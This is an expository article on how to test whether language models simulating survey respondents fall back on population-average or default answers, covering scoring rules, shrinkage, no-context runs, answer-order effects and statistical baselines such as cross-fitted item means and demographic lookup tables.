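# Population-average answers in language models: how to test for them and what they mean for simulated survey respondents

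## Why the average is the best guess when nothing is known about a person

Survey researchers measure opinions, habits and personality by putting the same questions to many people. A question together with its answer scale is called an item. The European Social Survey, which covers some thirty countries, includes this one: "The government should take measures to reduce differences in income levels." Respondents pick a number from 1 (agree strongly) to 5 (disagree strongly). *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) lists it among 47 questions on values and opinions from the survey's latest wave. The item mean is the average human answer to an item, and a person's deviation is their answer minus that mean. Someone who answers 4 where the mean is 2.5 has a deviation of +1.5.

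Large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how a passage is likely to continue, can fill in such questionnaires too. A researcher describes a person in the prompt, adds the item and records the number the model returns. The description, called the persona, can be anything from a line of demographics to a record of several hundred answers. Researchers and companies want this because fieldwork is slow and expensive. But the number may be what people usually answer, or what the model usually answers, and have little to do with the person described. It may still look accurate, because usual answers are often close to right.

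The simulation of survey respondents with language models began with groups. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced the "silicon sample", a set of model-generated respondents with demographic personas. They turned thousands of participants in American surveys into short first-person backstories ("Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white.") and had OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 continue the text. To find the share of a population that votes a certain way, one can take the share among people with each backstory, multiply it by how common that backstory is, and add up the results. A representative survey supplies how common each backstory is, so the model only has to supply how people with each backstory vote. Argyle and colleagues add that this "does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual".

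A digital twin is a model given a long record of one real person in its prompt and told to answer as that person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and put the transcripts, which averaged about 6,500 words, into the prompt. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, released Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building twins, with answers from 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions.

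### The best single guess

In a made-up example, 100 people answer the income item: 34 choose 1, 24 choose 2, 12 choose 3, 18 choose 4 and 12 choose 5. A forecaster then has to predict, as a number, the answer of one more person from the same population, knowing nothing about that person. The best number depends on the rule for scoring errors.

| Guess | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Exact matches |
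|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mode, or most common answer) | 4.26 | 1.50 | 34% |
| 2 (the median, or middle answer) | 2.26 | 1.18 | 24% |
| 2.5 (the mean) | 2.01 | 1.26 | 0% |
| 3 (the midpoint of the scale) | 2.26 | 1.34 | 12% |
| One of the 100 answers, drawn at random | 4.02 | 1.57 | 23% |

The mean is the best guess under squared error. For any constant guess, the average squared error equals the variance of the answers (here 2.01) plus the squared distance between the guess and the mean, so the error is smallest when the guess is the mean, 2.5. Under absolute error, the best guess is the median. Raising a guess slightly brings it closer to every answer above it and takes it further from every answer below, so raising it reduces the average error only while more answers lie above than below. Under exact match, a guess scores the share of people who gave that answer, so the best guess is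 the mode.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains that the mean is the best forecast under squared error and the median is the best under absolute error. It also shows that an informed forecaster can lose to an uninformed one when the forecast doesn't match the score. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process behind the price and predicted its true expected value each day, while another predicted 0.05 every day. The second had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the prices were so skewed that their median was less than half their mean. A language model that predicts the mean answer to a survey item with a skewed distribution can be penalized in the same way, though on a smaller scale.

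*Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018), a paper on sales forecasting, also gives the mode as the best guess when only an exact match counts as correct, but notes that this score typically has little practical relevance. The score is highly relevant to survey simulation. Park and colleagues count a simulated answer to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, as correct when it is the option the person chose. Guessing the sample's most common answer to each question scores 59.3% on this measure, about the same as their demographic personas at 60.4%.

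Random draws from the 100 answers, shown in the last row of the table, reproduce the population's spread of opinion, so simulated respondents made this way would look far more lifelike than a column of 2.5s. But as predictions of particular people, the draws have exactly twice the squared error of the average. When nothing is known about anyone, a researcher has to choose between realistic variety and the smallest error per person.

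### How far evidence should move the guess

Now let some information arrive. Statisticians call the expectation beforehand the prior and the new information the evidence. When the positions of people in the population and the errors in the evidence both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, the best prediction has a simple form:

prediction = population mean + weight × (evidence − population mean)

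weight = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + error variance of the evidence)

A weight of 0 returns the population mean, and a weight of 1 takes the evidence at face value. Anything in between pulls the evidence towards the mean, which statisticians call shrinkage. The weight depends on how much people differ on the item and on the error variance of the evidence. If people barely differ, the weight is small even for decent evidence, because an unusual reading is more likely to come from error than from an unusual person. If the evidence is only loosely connected to the item, its error variance is large and the weight is again small. The amount of text does not appear in the formula, and a thousand pages about someone's holidays might leave the error variance on the income item unchanged.

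People's own answers also contain noise, because someone asked the same question twice doesn't always choose the same number. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured this noise using the part of Twin-2K-500 in which participants answered the same items twice, a median of about four weeks apart. They found that 61.2% of the variance in people's deviations from item means persisted and the other 38.8% did not. If the same split holds for the made-up income item, which has a variance of about 2.0, then about 1.2 of that variance is stable differences between people and 0.8 is noise.

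In the weak case, someone reads a few dozen social media posts by Anna, an invented respondent, mostly about gardening, and estimates that she would answer 5. Suppose such estimates have an error variance of 10.8, so they typically miss by more than three points. (This is a sketch, because the normal model ignores the ends of the scale.) The weight is 1.2 ÷ 12, or 0.1, and the prediction is 2.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 2.75. In the strong case, Anna herself answered 5 to this same item last month. The error variance is now just the noise of 0.8, the weight is 1.2 ÷ 2.0, or 0.6, and the prediction is 2.5 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 4.0. Although both pieces of evidence point to 5, her earlier answer justifies moving the prediction a point and a half from the average, compared with a quarter of a point for the estimate from her posts.

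Even Anna's earlier answer of 5 does not justify predicting a 5 again. Some of the people who chose 5 last month did so partly by chance, so the group's average answer will move back toward the population average.

Good predictions therefore vary less from person to person than real answers do. If a forecaster had everyone's answer from last month and used it perfectly, the predictions would have 60% of the standard deviation of the human answers. With evidence as weak as the gardening posts, they would have about 25%. So a narrow spread does not by itself show that a model failed to use the information it was given.

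*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) also treats the underlying model as the prior, the person's record as the evidence, and the twin's answer as a combination of the two. The twins' answers varied less than those of their human counterparts on 154 of 164 new outcomes, and the paper concludes that the answers are overly "shrunk" towards the underlying model. The narrower spread is not enough to show that the shrinkage is excessive, because even the best possible predictions from the records would vary less than the human answers. Showing that would require evidence that the records contained more information about the outcomes than the twins' answers reflected.

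A second complication is that the formula shrinks predictions towards the population mean, whereas a model can only start from its own default answer. If that default is half a point below the population mean, and the model otherwise weighs evidence correctly, its predictions will still be too low, especially when the evidence is weak. The error is 0.45 points at a weight of 0.1 and 0.2 points at a weight of 0.6.

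### Four things a model can fall back on

"The average" can mean several things. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) use "prior" both for how people in general tend to score and for how a model answers without personal information, but their experiment separates the two. They asked models to complete a personality questionnaire from a user's Facebook posts, and compared the results with the middle of the scale, published population means, random draws from the published distribution, and the same models' answers without the posts.

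Adding demographic groups gives four possible fallbacks, and we can use the income item to tell them all apart. The numbers are again invented. Anna is now 58, owns a business and has a high income.

| Fallback | What it rests on | Value for Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Scale midpoint | The answer scale alone | 3 |
| Population prior | The answers of the whole population | mean of 2.5 |
| Group prior | The answers of people who share her demographics | mean of 3.6 |
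| Model default | What the model answers when told nothing about her | 2 |

Anna's own answer is 5.

Guessing the scale midpoint requires no data about people, and it can still be fairly accurate because the human mean is near the middle on many items.

The population prior is the distribution of answers in the whole population, and the mean, median and mode are three ways to summarize it as a single guess. The prior depends on which population is chosen. The norms that Di Cursi and colleagues used come from more than 130,000 visitors to a university website in the late 1990s and early 2000s. These visitors were mostly American and all self-selected, and they may not resemble the Facebook users whose scores the models had to predict.

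A group prior narrows the population to people like Anna. A table of how each demographic group answered is enough to build one, without a language model. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared such a table with four language models, and none of them predicted individual answers to the General Social Survey better than the table did. A model given a persona can also produce something like a group prior, such as a typical answer for the persona's country. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated European Social Survey respondents in 30 countries. Adding the country's name to a minimal demographic profile raised the median correlation between simulated and real country means from −0.03 to 0.52, and richer profiles brought no consistent further gain.

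A model's answer for a Danish respondent may not reflect what Danes themselves think. Wang points out that a country label could move a model towards the country's measured attitudes or towards what people say about the country, and that the output looks the same either way. What people say can be inaccurate, since human raters agree with one another about what a nation is like while being wrong about its average personality. The group prior a model produces from a label can therefore differ from one computed from survey data.

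The model default varies between models. Wightman and colleagues put their questions to ten commercial models twenty times each with no persona. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tended to answer at the midpoint of the scale, so for those two the first and last rows of the table would often be the same. Whether a default is also near the human average has to be measured for each model and item.

One answer is rarely enough to tell which fallback a model used. Suppose a model receives Anna's full record and answers 3. That could be the midpoint, the population mean rounded up, or a default of 2 that has moved one step towards her real opinion. In the last case, the record did have an effect. Telling these apart requires many items on which the midpoint, the population mean, the default and her real opinion all differ, and a run of the same model without the persona.

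### When the average is the wrong answer

A person's answer to an item is the item mean plus that person's deviation from it. When a model receives information about the person, does its answer move from its fallback towards the person's actual answer, and by as much as the information warrants? Individual fidelity is the degree to which the model's predicted deviations match each person's actual deviation.

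An empty persona gives no reason to depart from the population average, so the average is the right answer. The same is true when the persona contains only details unrelated to the survey question. For example, if the average is 2.5 and the persona mentions only Anna's tomatoes, 2.5 is still the right answer.

Presenting the average as Anna's own answer is a mistake, even if it was the best available prediction. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) measures the difference between the two. It compares 14,000 synthetic respondents, each built from the attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, with those participants on 15 attitude questions. The attributes accounted for only 19.2% of the variance in the human answers. Real people's answers correlated 0.44 with the typical answer for their profile, while those from Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini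 correlated 0.59 and 0.55, so the synthetic respondents were more typical of their profiles than the people were. The models' answers correlated only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the matched individuals.

Predicting the typical answer for each profile would have given a correlation of 0.44 with individuals' answers, which is also higher than either of those last two figures. The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because estimating the typical answer required other respondents' answers to the same questions, which the models did not have. Still, it means that the answers the models gave for single respondents were approximations of the group's answer, and not especially close ones.

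When we know only what group a person belongs to, it is more honest to report a distribution of answers than a single answer. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* treats a forecast as the whole predictive distribution, and Gneiting likewise holds that forecasts should be probabilistic. For Anna, that would mean reporting what share of people like her choose each of the five options, which nobody could mistake for her own answer.

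A model can also go wrong by leaving relevant information unused. If Anna's record shows that she answered 5 on this item last month and the model still answers 2.5, its answer is a point and a half below the prediction that simple arithmetic would give. Real cases are less clear because the record seldom contains the same question. A twin's record might cover personality, reasoning tests and spending habits, while the new item asks about hiring algorithms. If the model's answer then stays near the average, the record may contain nothing useful about hiring algorithms, or it may contain something the model failed to use. Ahn and colleagues ran into this problem when their model's predictions captured far more of people's individual views on policy questions than on other questions, although stable differences between people were about as large on both. They write that the comparison cannot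 settle which explanation is right.

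## Running the model with no information about the person

A no-context run measures the model default. The researcher runs the model on the same prompt that the persona runs will use, leaving out the persona but keeping the item, the answer scale and the formatting instructions. Some papers call this condition "empty persona", "no-text" or "null model".

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) included such a run in a study of the LISS panel, which surveys the same Dutch households year after year. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 received only the text of each question, its variable name and type, and the allowed answers. The researchers asked it each question 500 times, to match the 500 people in their sample, and compared the two sets of answers. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling,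 Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) did much the same with six open models on American and German surveys, running each question once for every participant.

Runs of the same prompt differ only in the random draw that picks each word, so 500 runs are not equivalent to 500 respondents. If a model answers 2 on the income item in 490 of 500 runs, that shows how much probability the model assigns to 2, not how much people disagree.

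### What the prompt asks for

In a prompt without a persona, a researcher can ask for the model's own opinion ("What do you think?") or for an estimate of how other people would answer ("How would a typical adult in this country answer?"). A model trained as an assistant may respond to the first question with a cautious answer or none.

*Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three framings on items drawn mostly from large American and international surveys. Three models answered as themselves, played a person with a given profile, or predicted which option that person would pick. In all three framings, the answers leaned towards the kinder, safer or more socially approved option, most when the models answered as themselves and least when they predicted. The models had no profile when they answered as themselves, so only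 the comparison between playing and predicting isolates the effect of the wording.

Naming a population changes the task further. Wang's European simulations showed how much a country's name alone can change a model's answers, so a prompt about a typical Dane measures something closer to the model's prior about Danes than to its default. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers, always names a population. Even its most general prompts contain a description such as "an Amazon Mechanical Turk worker based in the United States" (Mechanical Turk is a website for small paid tasks). Its scores therefore measure how well a model estimates the answers of a named population rather than the model's default.

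If the prompt also leaves out the date, a default answer that looks wrong against this year's survey may be close to an older one. *ChronoCulture* (2026) compared undated predictions with the survey years available for each item. The newest year was the most common match, but in every model earlier years together accounted for more than half of the items. For Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, the newest year was the best match only slightly more often than if the year had been picked at random.

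The safest prompt to compare with persona runs is the persona prompt with only the persona removed. Li and colleagues use "You are a survey respondent." A prompt about the typical adult is also worth running, but separately, because it measures the model's estimate of the population prior.

### How the answer is read

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. A researcher can measure the model's default answers by looking up the probabilities of the answer letters, having the model answer many times and counting the results, or asking it to state what percentage of people would choose each option. The first two methods should agree when the answer is a single letter and the software samples from the probabilities unchanged. Asking for percentages is a different task and can produce a very different default.

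In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) gave three open models questions from the World Values Survey without naming any group. Their survey data covered 66 countries and regions. They measured the spread of answers with normalized entropy, which is 0 when all the probability is on one option and 1 when every option is equally likely. Human answers averaged 0.77.

| Model | Spread of token probabilities | Spread of stated percentages | Questions with the same top answer in both |
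|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.17 | 0.85 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.51 | 0.83 | 61% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.42 | 0.87 | 56% |

The token probabilities were far more concentrated than human opinion, and the stated percentages were somewhat too even. On about a third or more of the questions, the two methods gave different most likely answers. A paper that reports "the model's default" therefore needs to say how the answer was read.

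Temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, also changes the default. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model gives options 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, for a mean of 1.4. At a temperature of 2 these become about 52%, 28% and 20%, and the mean rises to about 1.7. At a temperature of 0 the model always answers 1. Raising the temperature spreads out the answers and moves the mean towards the middle of the scale, but the most likely answer stays the same.

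In practice, changing the temperature can have a tiny effect on the mean. Li and colleagues found that it moved their measure of bias for GPT-4.1-mini by no more than 0.01, probably because little probability is left to spread across the other options when one already holds nearly all of it. Temperature can also distort the probabilities a model returns. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash returned 100% for a single option at temperature 0, so they had to query it at temperature 1 to recover the underlying values.

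### Answer order and refusals

Models can favour an option because of its place in the list or the letter in front of it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) asked 43 models 25 questions from an American census survey and found that the models generally preferred whichever answer was labelled A. GPT-4 chose the first option 63% of the time in an experiment by Brucks and Toubia (2025), and 54% of the time when symbols replaced the letters, according to a summary in *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026).

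Models can also favour options near the end of the list. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved average answers towards those options by about a fifth of the scale's length. On the five-point income item, that would be 0.8 points, more than three times the shift that Anna's gardening posts justified. The models in that experiment were given demographic personas, but the paper attributes the effect to the underlying model.

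Recent models are often less affected by the order of the options. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) ran each of its questions 33 times, 21 times in one order and 12 times in the other. Being listed first added only 2.1 percentage points to an answer's share, and for 82.7% of the question-model pairs, the answer was the same in all 33 runs. The exception was GPT-5-mini, which on follow-up questions leaned 15.8 points towards the first option in one format and 23.3 points towards the last in another, so results from one format are a poor guide to results in another.

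The usual remedy is to show each item's answer options in both orders equally often and convert the answers back to the original scale. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, calls reordering the only workable remedy for hosted models that return only text, since the alternatives need token probabilities. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) avoids the problem by having models answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

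Averaging over both orders can create a false default, though. A model that always picks the first option will answer 1 in one order and 5 in the other, for an average of 3, which looks like a moderate opinion. Researchers can distinguish it from a model that answers 3 in both orders only by looking at the results for each order separately.

Refusals raise a similar problem. Suppose a model answers 2 in 60 of 100 runs and declines in the other 40. Dropping the refusals gives a default of 2, while counting them as the midpoint, 3, gives 2.4. Asking again until the model answers keeps all 100 runs but may select for unusual answers, especially if the researcher raises the temperature each time. Hu and colleagues allowed up to five retries at a higher temperature when a model failed to return usable percentages.

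Measuring answers by token probabilities can hide refusals, because researchers usually rescale the probabilities of the answer letters to add up to one. If the letters had only 5% of the probability and the opening words of a refusal had the rest, the rescaled numbers would still look normal. Hu and colleagues checked for this in their base models, which have had no training as assistants, and found that the answer letters had nearly all the probability, 98% even in a very small model. Results from a no-context run should include the answer letters' total probability before rescaling, or the refusal rate, for each item.

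### Is the default the human average?

When a model has no information about the person, its answer is generally not the population average. The answer is often a common one, and it can be close to the average on particular items, but the model's answers differ from survey results both in how spread out they are and in where they are centered.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers with American opinion polls and found that the answers represented some demographic groups much better than others. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then showed that such comparisons can mislead. When they randomized the order of the options, the models' answers approached an even spread, and the models seemed to agree most with the groups whose own answers were most evenly spread.

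The newer results of Liu and colleagues have the same problem. They asked each model for percentages without naming a country, then scored how closely those percentages matched each country's answers, where 1 is a perfect match. OLMo's closest match after the United States was Mongolia, a country that hardly appears in its training text. The bottom row shows the score for an even spread over all the options.

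| | United States | Mongolia | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.905 | 0.879 | 0.783 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.906 | 0.875 | 0.772 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.892 | 0.888 | 0.767 |
| Even spread | 0.800 | 0.863 | 0.750 |

Mongolian opinion is so evenly divided on these questions that almost any flat distribution of answers fits it. The models fit opinion in Mongolia and Myanmar only 0.01 to 0.03 better than an even spread does, but they fit opinion in the United States about 0.10 better. So even when prompted for how "humans" answer, the models give answers that lean considerably more American than the world's actual answers do.

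With no information about the respondents, GPT-5.4's answers matched Dutch opinion poorly. Jia and colleagues measured the difference between the model's answers and the panel's with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. On the panel's regular questions, the divergence averaged 0.530 without any information and 0.375 when the prompt contained 34 background facts about each respondent. The share of individual answers that the model got exactly right improved much less, from 47.8% to 50.7%. Peng and colleagues' twins were likewise only slightly more accurate than an empty persona.

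Some of that large distance comes from the method. Five hundred runs of the same prompt tend to produce mostly the same answer, which increases the divergence even if that answer is the one most people chose. The divergence also doesn't show whether the model's default was above or below the human mean.

For each survey, Fröhling and colleagues picked the ten questions on which people agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. Without a persona, the models came closer to the human distribution on the questions with more agreement. One would expect this if the default is a single popular answer, which can represent a population that mostly agrees but not one that is evenly split. With personas, the models came closer on the questions with less agreement, and the fit was better on average than without personas, however the researchers chose the details in them.

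The default answer is biased in a fairly predictable direction. With demographic profiles in the prompt, Li and colleagues found an average shift of 0.059 towards the socially desirable answer and 0.066 towards the answer that avoids harm. Their measure divides the difference in mean answers by the number of options, so both shifts are about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The three models they ran without a profile shifted further. The average shift was close to zero on items about softening negative emotions.

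Asking for an estimate of a named population does not close the gap either. Hu and colleagues score a model by how much closer it comes to the human distribution than an even spread does:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance ÷ even spread's distance)

The distance is the share of answers that would have to move to make the two distributions identical. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scored highest of the 45 models at 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. On the questions about whole populations, Claude's estimates misplaced about 20% of answers, compared with 34% for an even spread. Scores rose with model size and general knowledge, so current models probably estimate populations better, but their default answers would not necessarily improve.

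### Where the default comes from

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text written by a very large number of people. If 60% of the people who write about a question take one side and 40% take the other, the model predicts best by giving the two sides those probabilities. The resulting model, called a base model, should therefore reproduce a range of opinions, although these are the opinions of people who write, weighted by how much they write. That may be one reason the percentages that Liu and colleagues collected fit the United States much better than Myanmar.

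In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that follow written guidelines. Hu and colleagues argue that this pushes the model to concentrate on one highly rated answer instead of spreading across all the highly rated answers. In the standard mathematical account, the target of this training is a distribution in which each answer's share is its base-model share multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

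If the reward multiplies the majority's weight in the 60/40 split by four, the weights become 2.4 and 0.4, and the majority view rises to 86%. If it multiplies the minority's weight instead, they become 0.6 and 1.6, and the minority view leads with 73%. The same mechanism can therefore narrow the answers or move them to the other side, depending on what the raters liked.

Both effects show up when researchers compare base models with their post-trained versions. Li and colleagues compared five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, and found that post-training increased the lean towards benevolent answers in four of them, most of all in the largest. Hu and colleagues studied narrowing in 13 pairs and found that the benefit of post-training fell almost in a straight line as human disagreement rose (a correlation of −0.94). Post-training added up to 40 points to the score on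 questions where people largely agreed, stopped helping at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, and lowered the score beyond that. Human answers to the World Values Survey average 0.77 on this measure, so a typical question there is close to that threshold.

Whether post-training makes a model a better or worse simulator overall depends on how researchers obtain its answers. In *SimBench*, the post-trained Qwen2.5-72B scored 27.6 and its base version scored 13.3. But Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from the base models and asked the post-trained models for percentages. When they read token probabilities from the post-trained models too, those models' scores dropped sharply, in many cases far below zero.

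*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) instead measured how much probability each model gave to the responses people actually made. In almost every pair, the base version gave those responses a higher probability than the post-trained version did. The average effects were small (0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models), but the gap between base and instruction-tuned models grew with each generation of Qwen. The two papers are compatible if post-training makes models better at reporting people's opinions but worse at responding as people do. Neither paper provides much evidence about the strongest commercial models, because their developers do not release the base versions.

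### Describing opinion and answering from it

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, isolated this difference with a coin-flip test. They told models the exact probability of heads for a biased coin and asked for a simulated flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated odds, and ignorance can't explain the failure because the prompt gave the correct odds. The models came much closer when they wrote out a sequence of 30 flips or stated the probabilities.

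They then asked for the opinions of groups such as Democrats, or the people of a given country, on political questions, cultural values and books. The prompts named the group and in some runs included its answers to similar questions. Measured by the same distance as in *SimBench*, an even spread across the answers missed by 0.363. GPT-4 came closer when it stated percentages (0.229) or wrote out 30 sample answers (0.278), but was much further off when the researchers read its token probabilities (0.550).

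GPT-4 also described American groups slightly more accurately than people did. On the opinion and book questions, its error was 0.204, compared with 0.250 for crowd workers who guessed the same percentages. Meister and colleagues do not find this very reassuring, because nobody would base a social science survey on participants' guesses about what others think.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same gap in most general-purpose models, which were more accurate when they stated a distribution than when their answers were sampled one at a time. Models trained specifically on human behaviour tended to be more accurate on sampled answers. Centaur-70B, trained on choices from psychology experiments, came second on sampled answers and last on stated distributions. The gap therefore seems to depend on how a model is trained.

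Stated percentages have an advantage over token probabilities mainly because they show a more realistic amount of disagreement. When Liu and colleagues had models answer for a typical respondent of each country, the top answers from both methods were about equally close to the most common human answer. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.81 with stated percentages and 0.80 with token probabilities, where 1 is an exact match. Some of the realistic disagreement may just come from a tendency to spread percentages evenly, which scores well wherever opinion is divided.

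A model can therefore produce a fair estimate of the population prior and still not use it when answering. Suppose it gives percentages for the income item that average 2.5, the true mean, but answers 2 whenever it has to choose. Its predictions for people with little information on record will then start from 2, and giving it the national average may not help, just as giving it the coin's odds did not. Meister and colleagues suggest asking such a model for the percentages and drawing the simulated answers with separate software. That would correct the distribution for a population, but it would not determine which simulated answer to assign to Anna.

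## Building baselines that ignore the person

A no-context run compares a model with its own default. If that default is poor, a persona can raise the score just by moving answers closer to what most people say, even if the model has picked up nothing specific to Anna. Researchers therefore also need baselines, which are simple predictions made without a language model. Most baselines give everyone the same answer to an item, and the strongest vary the answer only by demographic group.

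| Baseline | What it requires | What a model shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random answers | The answer options | Its answers are not pure noise |
| Random draw from published norms | A published distribution | Its answers are closer to people's than a random stranger's would be |
| Scale midpoint | The answer scale | It can tell which way people lean, or something about the person |
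| Published norm mean | A published average | It fits this population better than the norms do, or it uses information about the person |
| Most common answer | Other people's answers to the item | On exact matches, it uses information about the person |
| Cross-fitted item mean | Other people's answers to the item | On squared error, it uses information about the person |
| Demographic lookup table | Those answers plus demographics | It gets more out of the persona than a table of group answers does |
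| Regression or random forest on the same demographics | Those answers plus demographics | It gets more out of the persona than standard statistics can get out of the demographics |

The table lists the baselines roughly from weakest to strongest, but the order depends on the score. On the made-up income item from earlier, uniform random answers match 20% of people exactly and miss by 1.65 points on average. Always answering 1, the most common answer, matches 34% but misses by 1.50 points on average, which is worse than the 1.34 points from always answering the scale midpoint.

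The baseline should therefore be the best constant guess for the score in use, which may be the mode, the median or the mean. Otherwise a model can beat the baseline just by guessing a better constant. Ahn and colleagues compare models with the item mean on measures based largely on absolute error, where the median would have been a little harder to beat. Their result still holds, because the models did worse than even the item mean.

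### Why a random draw is easy to beat

Random draws from published norms are an easy baseline to beat, even though they have the same average and spread as real people's answers.

Suppose that scores on a personality trait follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A person's score is then μ + σZ, where Z is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Guessing μ for everyone misses each person by σ|Z|, and the average size of Z is

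average of |Z| = 2 × ∫₀^∞ z × (1/√(2π)) × e^(−z²/2) dz = 2/√(2π) = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

because the integral of z × e^(−z²/2) from zero to infinity is 1. So always guessing the mean errs by about 0.80σ.

A random draw has the same distribution as the person's score but is independent of it. The variances of independent variables add up, so the difference between the two has a variance of 2σ² and a standard deviation of √2 × σ. The average error is then

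√2 × √(2/π) × σ = (2/√π) × σ ≈ 1.13σ

If answers are normally distributed, the average error from guessing with a draw is 41% larger than the error from guessing the mean. The ratio differs for other distributions, but a draw can't have a smaller average error than the mean under any of them. On the income item, the errors are 1.57 for a draw and 1.26 for the mean.

A model can therefore beat the draw without using any information about the person, by giving everyone the same answer, even if that answer isn't a good one. Under the normal distribution, any constant within about 0.94σ of the mean does better than the draw. For a trait with a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 0.7 on a five-point scale, that range is about 2.75 to 4.05, so a model that answered 3 for everyone would beat the draw.

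Di Cursi and colleagues use a random draw as their main baseline, and some of their models beat it without seeing anything the person had written. They recognize that beating this baseline does not show that a model is personalizing its answers.

### Norms from another time or population

Published norms require no new fieldwork, but they describe the people in the original study. If the average has shifted since then, or was never right for the people in the test, the published mean is not the best single guess to use for everyone.

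Guessing the norm mean for every person gives an average error of 0.80σ if that mean is correct, 0.90σ if it is off by half a standard deviation, and 1.17σ if it is off by a full standard deviation, which is worse than a random draw from the correct distribution. A model whose default happens to be closer to the current average will beat an inaccurate norm, and the win will look like knowledge of individuals.

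Differences between questionnaires can have the same effect. The norms that Di Cursi and colleagues used come from a 44-item personality questionnaire, while their models filled in its 60-item successor. Even if people had not changed, different items could produce a different average. The simplest check is to compare the norm mean with the mean of the people in the test. If the two differ noticeably, the baseline should come from the test sample.

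### Cross-fitting the item mean

Taking the baseline from the test sample creates a new problem, because each person's answer helps to determine the mean that will then predict it. Cross-fitting avoids this by predicting each person's answer only from other people's. With 2,000 participants and five groups, or folds, it works like this:

1. Divide the participants at random into five folds of 400.
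2. Set aside the fold that contains Anna.
3. For each item, average the answers of the 1,600 people in the other four folds.
4. Use these averages as the predictions for Anna and the other 399 people in her fold.
5. Repeat with each of the other folds set aside, until everyone has a prediction.
6. Score the predictions with the same formula, and on the same answers, as the model's predictions.

The mean used to predict Anna's answer excludes her own answer. For a simple average in a large sample, this makes almost no difference. Including a person's own answer among n answers shrinks the error by a fraction of 1/n, which is 5% with 20 people and 0.05% with 2,000. The exclusion matters much more for baselines that divide people into small groups. If Anna were the only person in her demographic group and her answer were included, the group's average would be her own answer, and the baseline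 would appear to predict it perfectly.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, show how large the advantage can be. They used a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees with 68 items about work, and scored simulated samples on their similarity to the human data, where 1 is a perfect match. One baseline was a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces how common each answer is and how answers to different items are related. A copula fitted to all 263 people scored 0.927, higher than the 0.886 for the real answers of 100 of those people. A copula fitted only to the other 163 people scored 0.824. The best language model scored 0.813, far below the first copula but close to the second.

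Ahn and colleagues also use a leave-one-out version of the item mean, which predicts each person's answer from the average of everyone else's. The higher a person's answer, the lower the average of the remaining answers, so within a single item the predictions and the answers have a correlation of exactly −1. The differences between the predictions are too small to affect the average error, but they make a correlation across people meaningless for this baseline. Ahn and colleagues instead correlate each person's answers with the predictions across items.

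In experiments, the average also has to come from people who saw the same version of the question. If half the participants read that a product costs $5 and the other half that it costs $50, the overall average is a poor guess for either half, and a model could beat it just by using the price. Ahn and colleagues therefore computed separate averages for each study, condition and outcome in a collection of 210 social science experiments.

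### Adding demographics

A demographic lookup table predicts a person's answer from the answers of people with the same characteristics. The more characteristics it uses, the fewer people match, so the table needs a rule for small groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* builds the table from half of the survey's respondents and takes its test cases from the other half. For the General Social Survey, the table uses the answers of people with the same education, race, sex and political views. If there are fewer than 20 of them, it uses people with the same education and race, and if there are still fewer than 20, it uses everyone.

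The back-off rule is needed even in a large survey. Five levels of education, three racial categories, two sexes and seven political positions make 210 possible combinations. Half of the 14,704 respondents would average about 35 people per combination, and many combinations would have far fewer.

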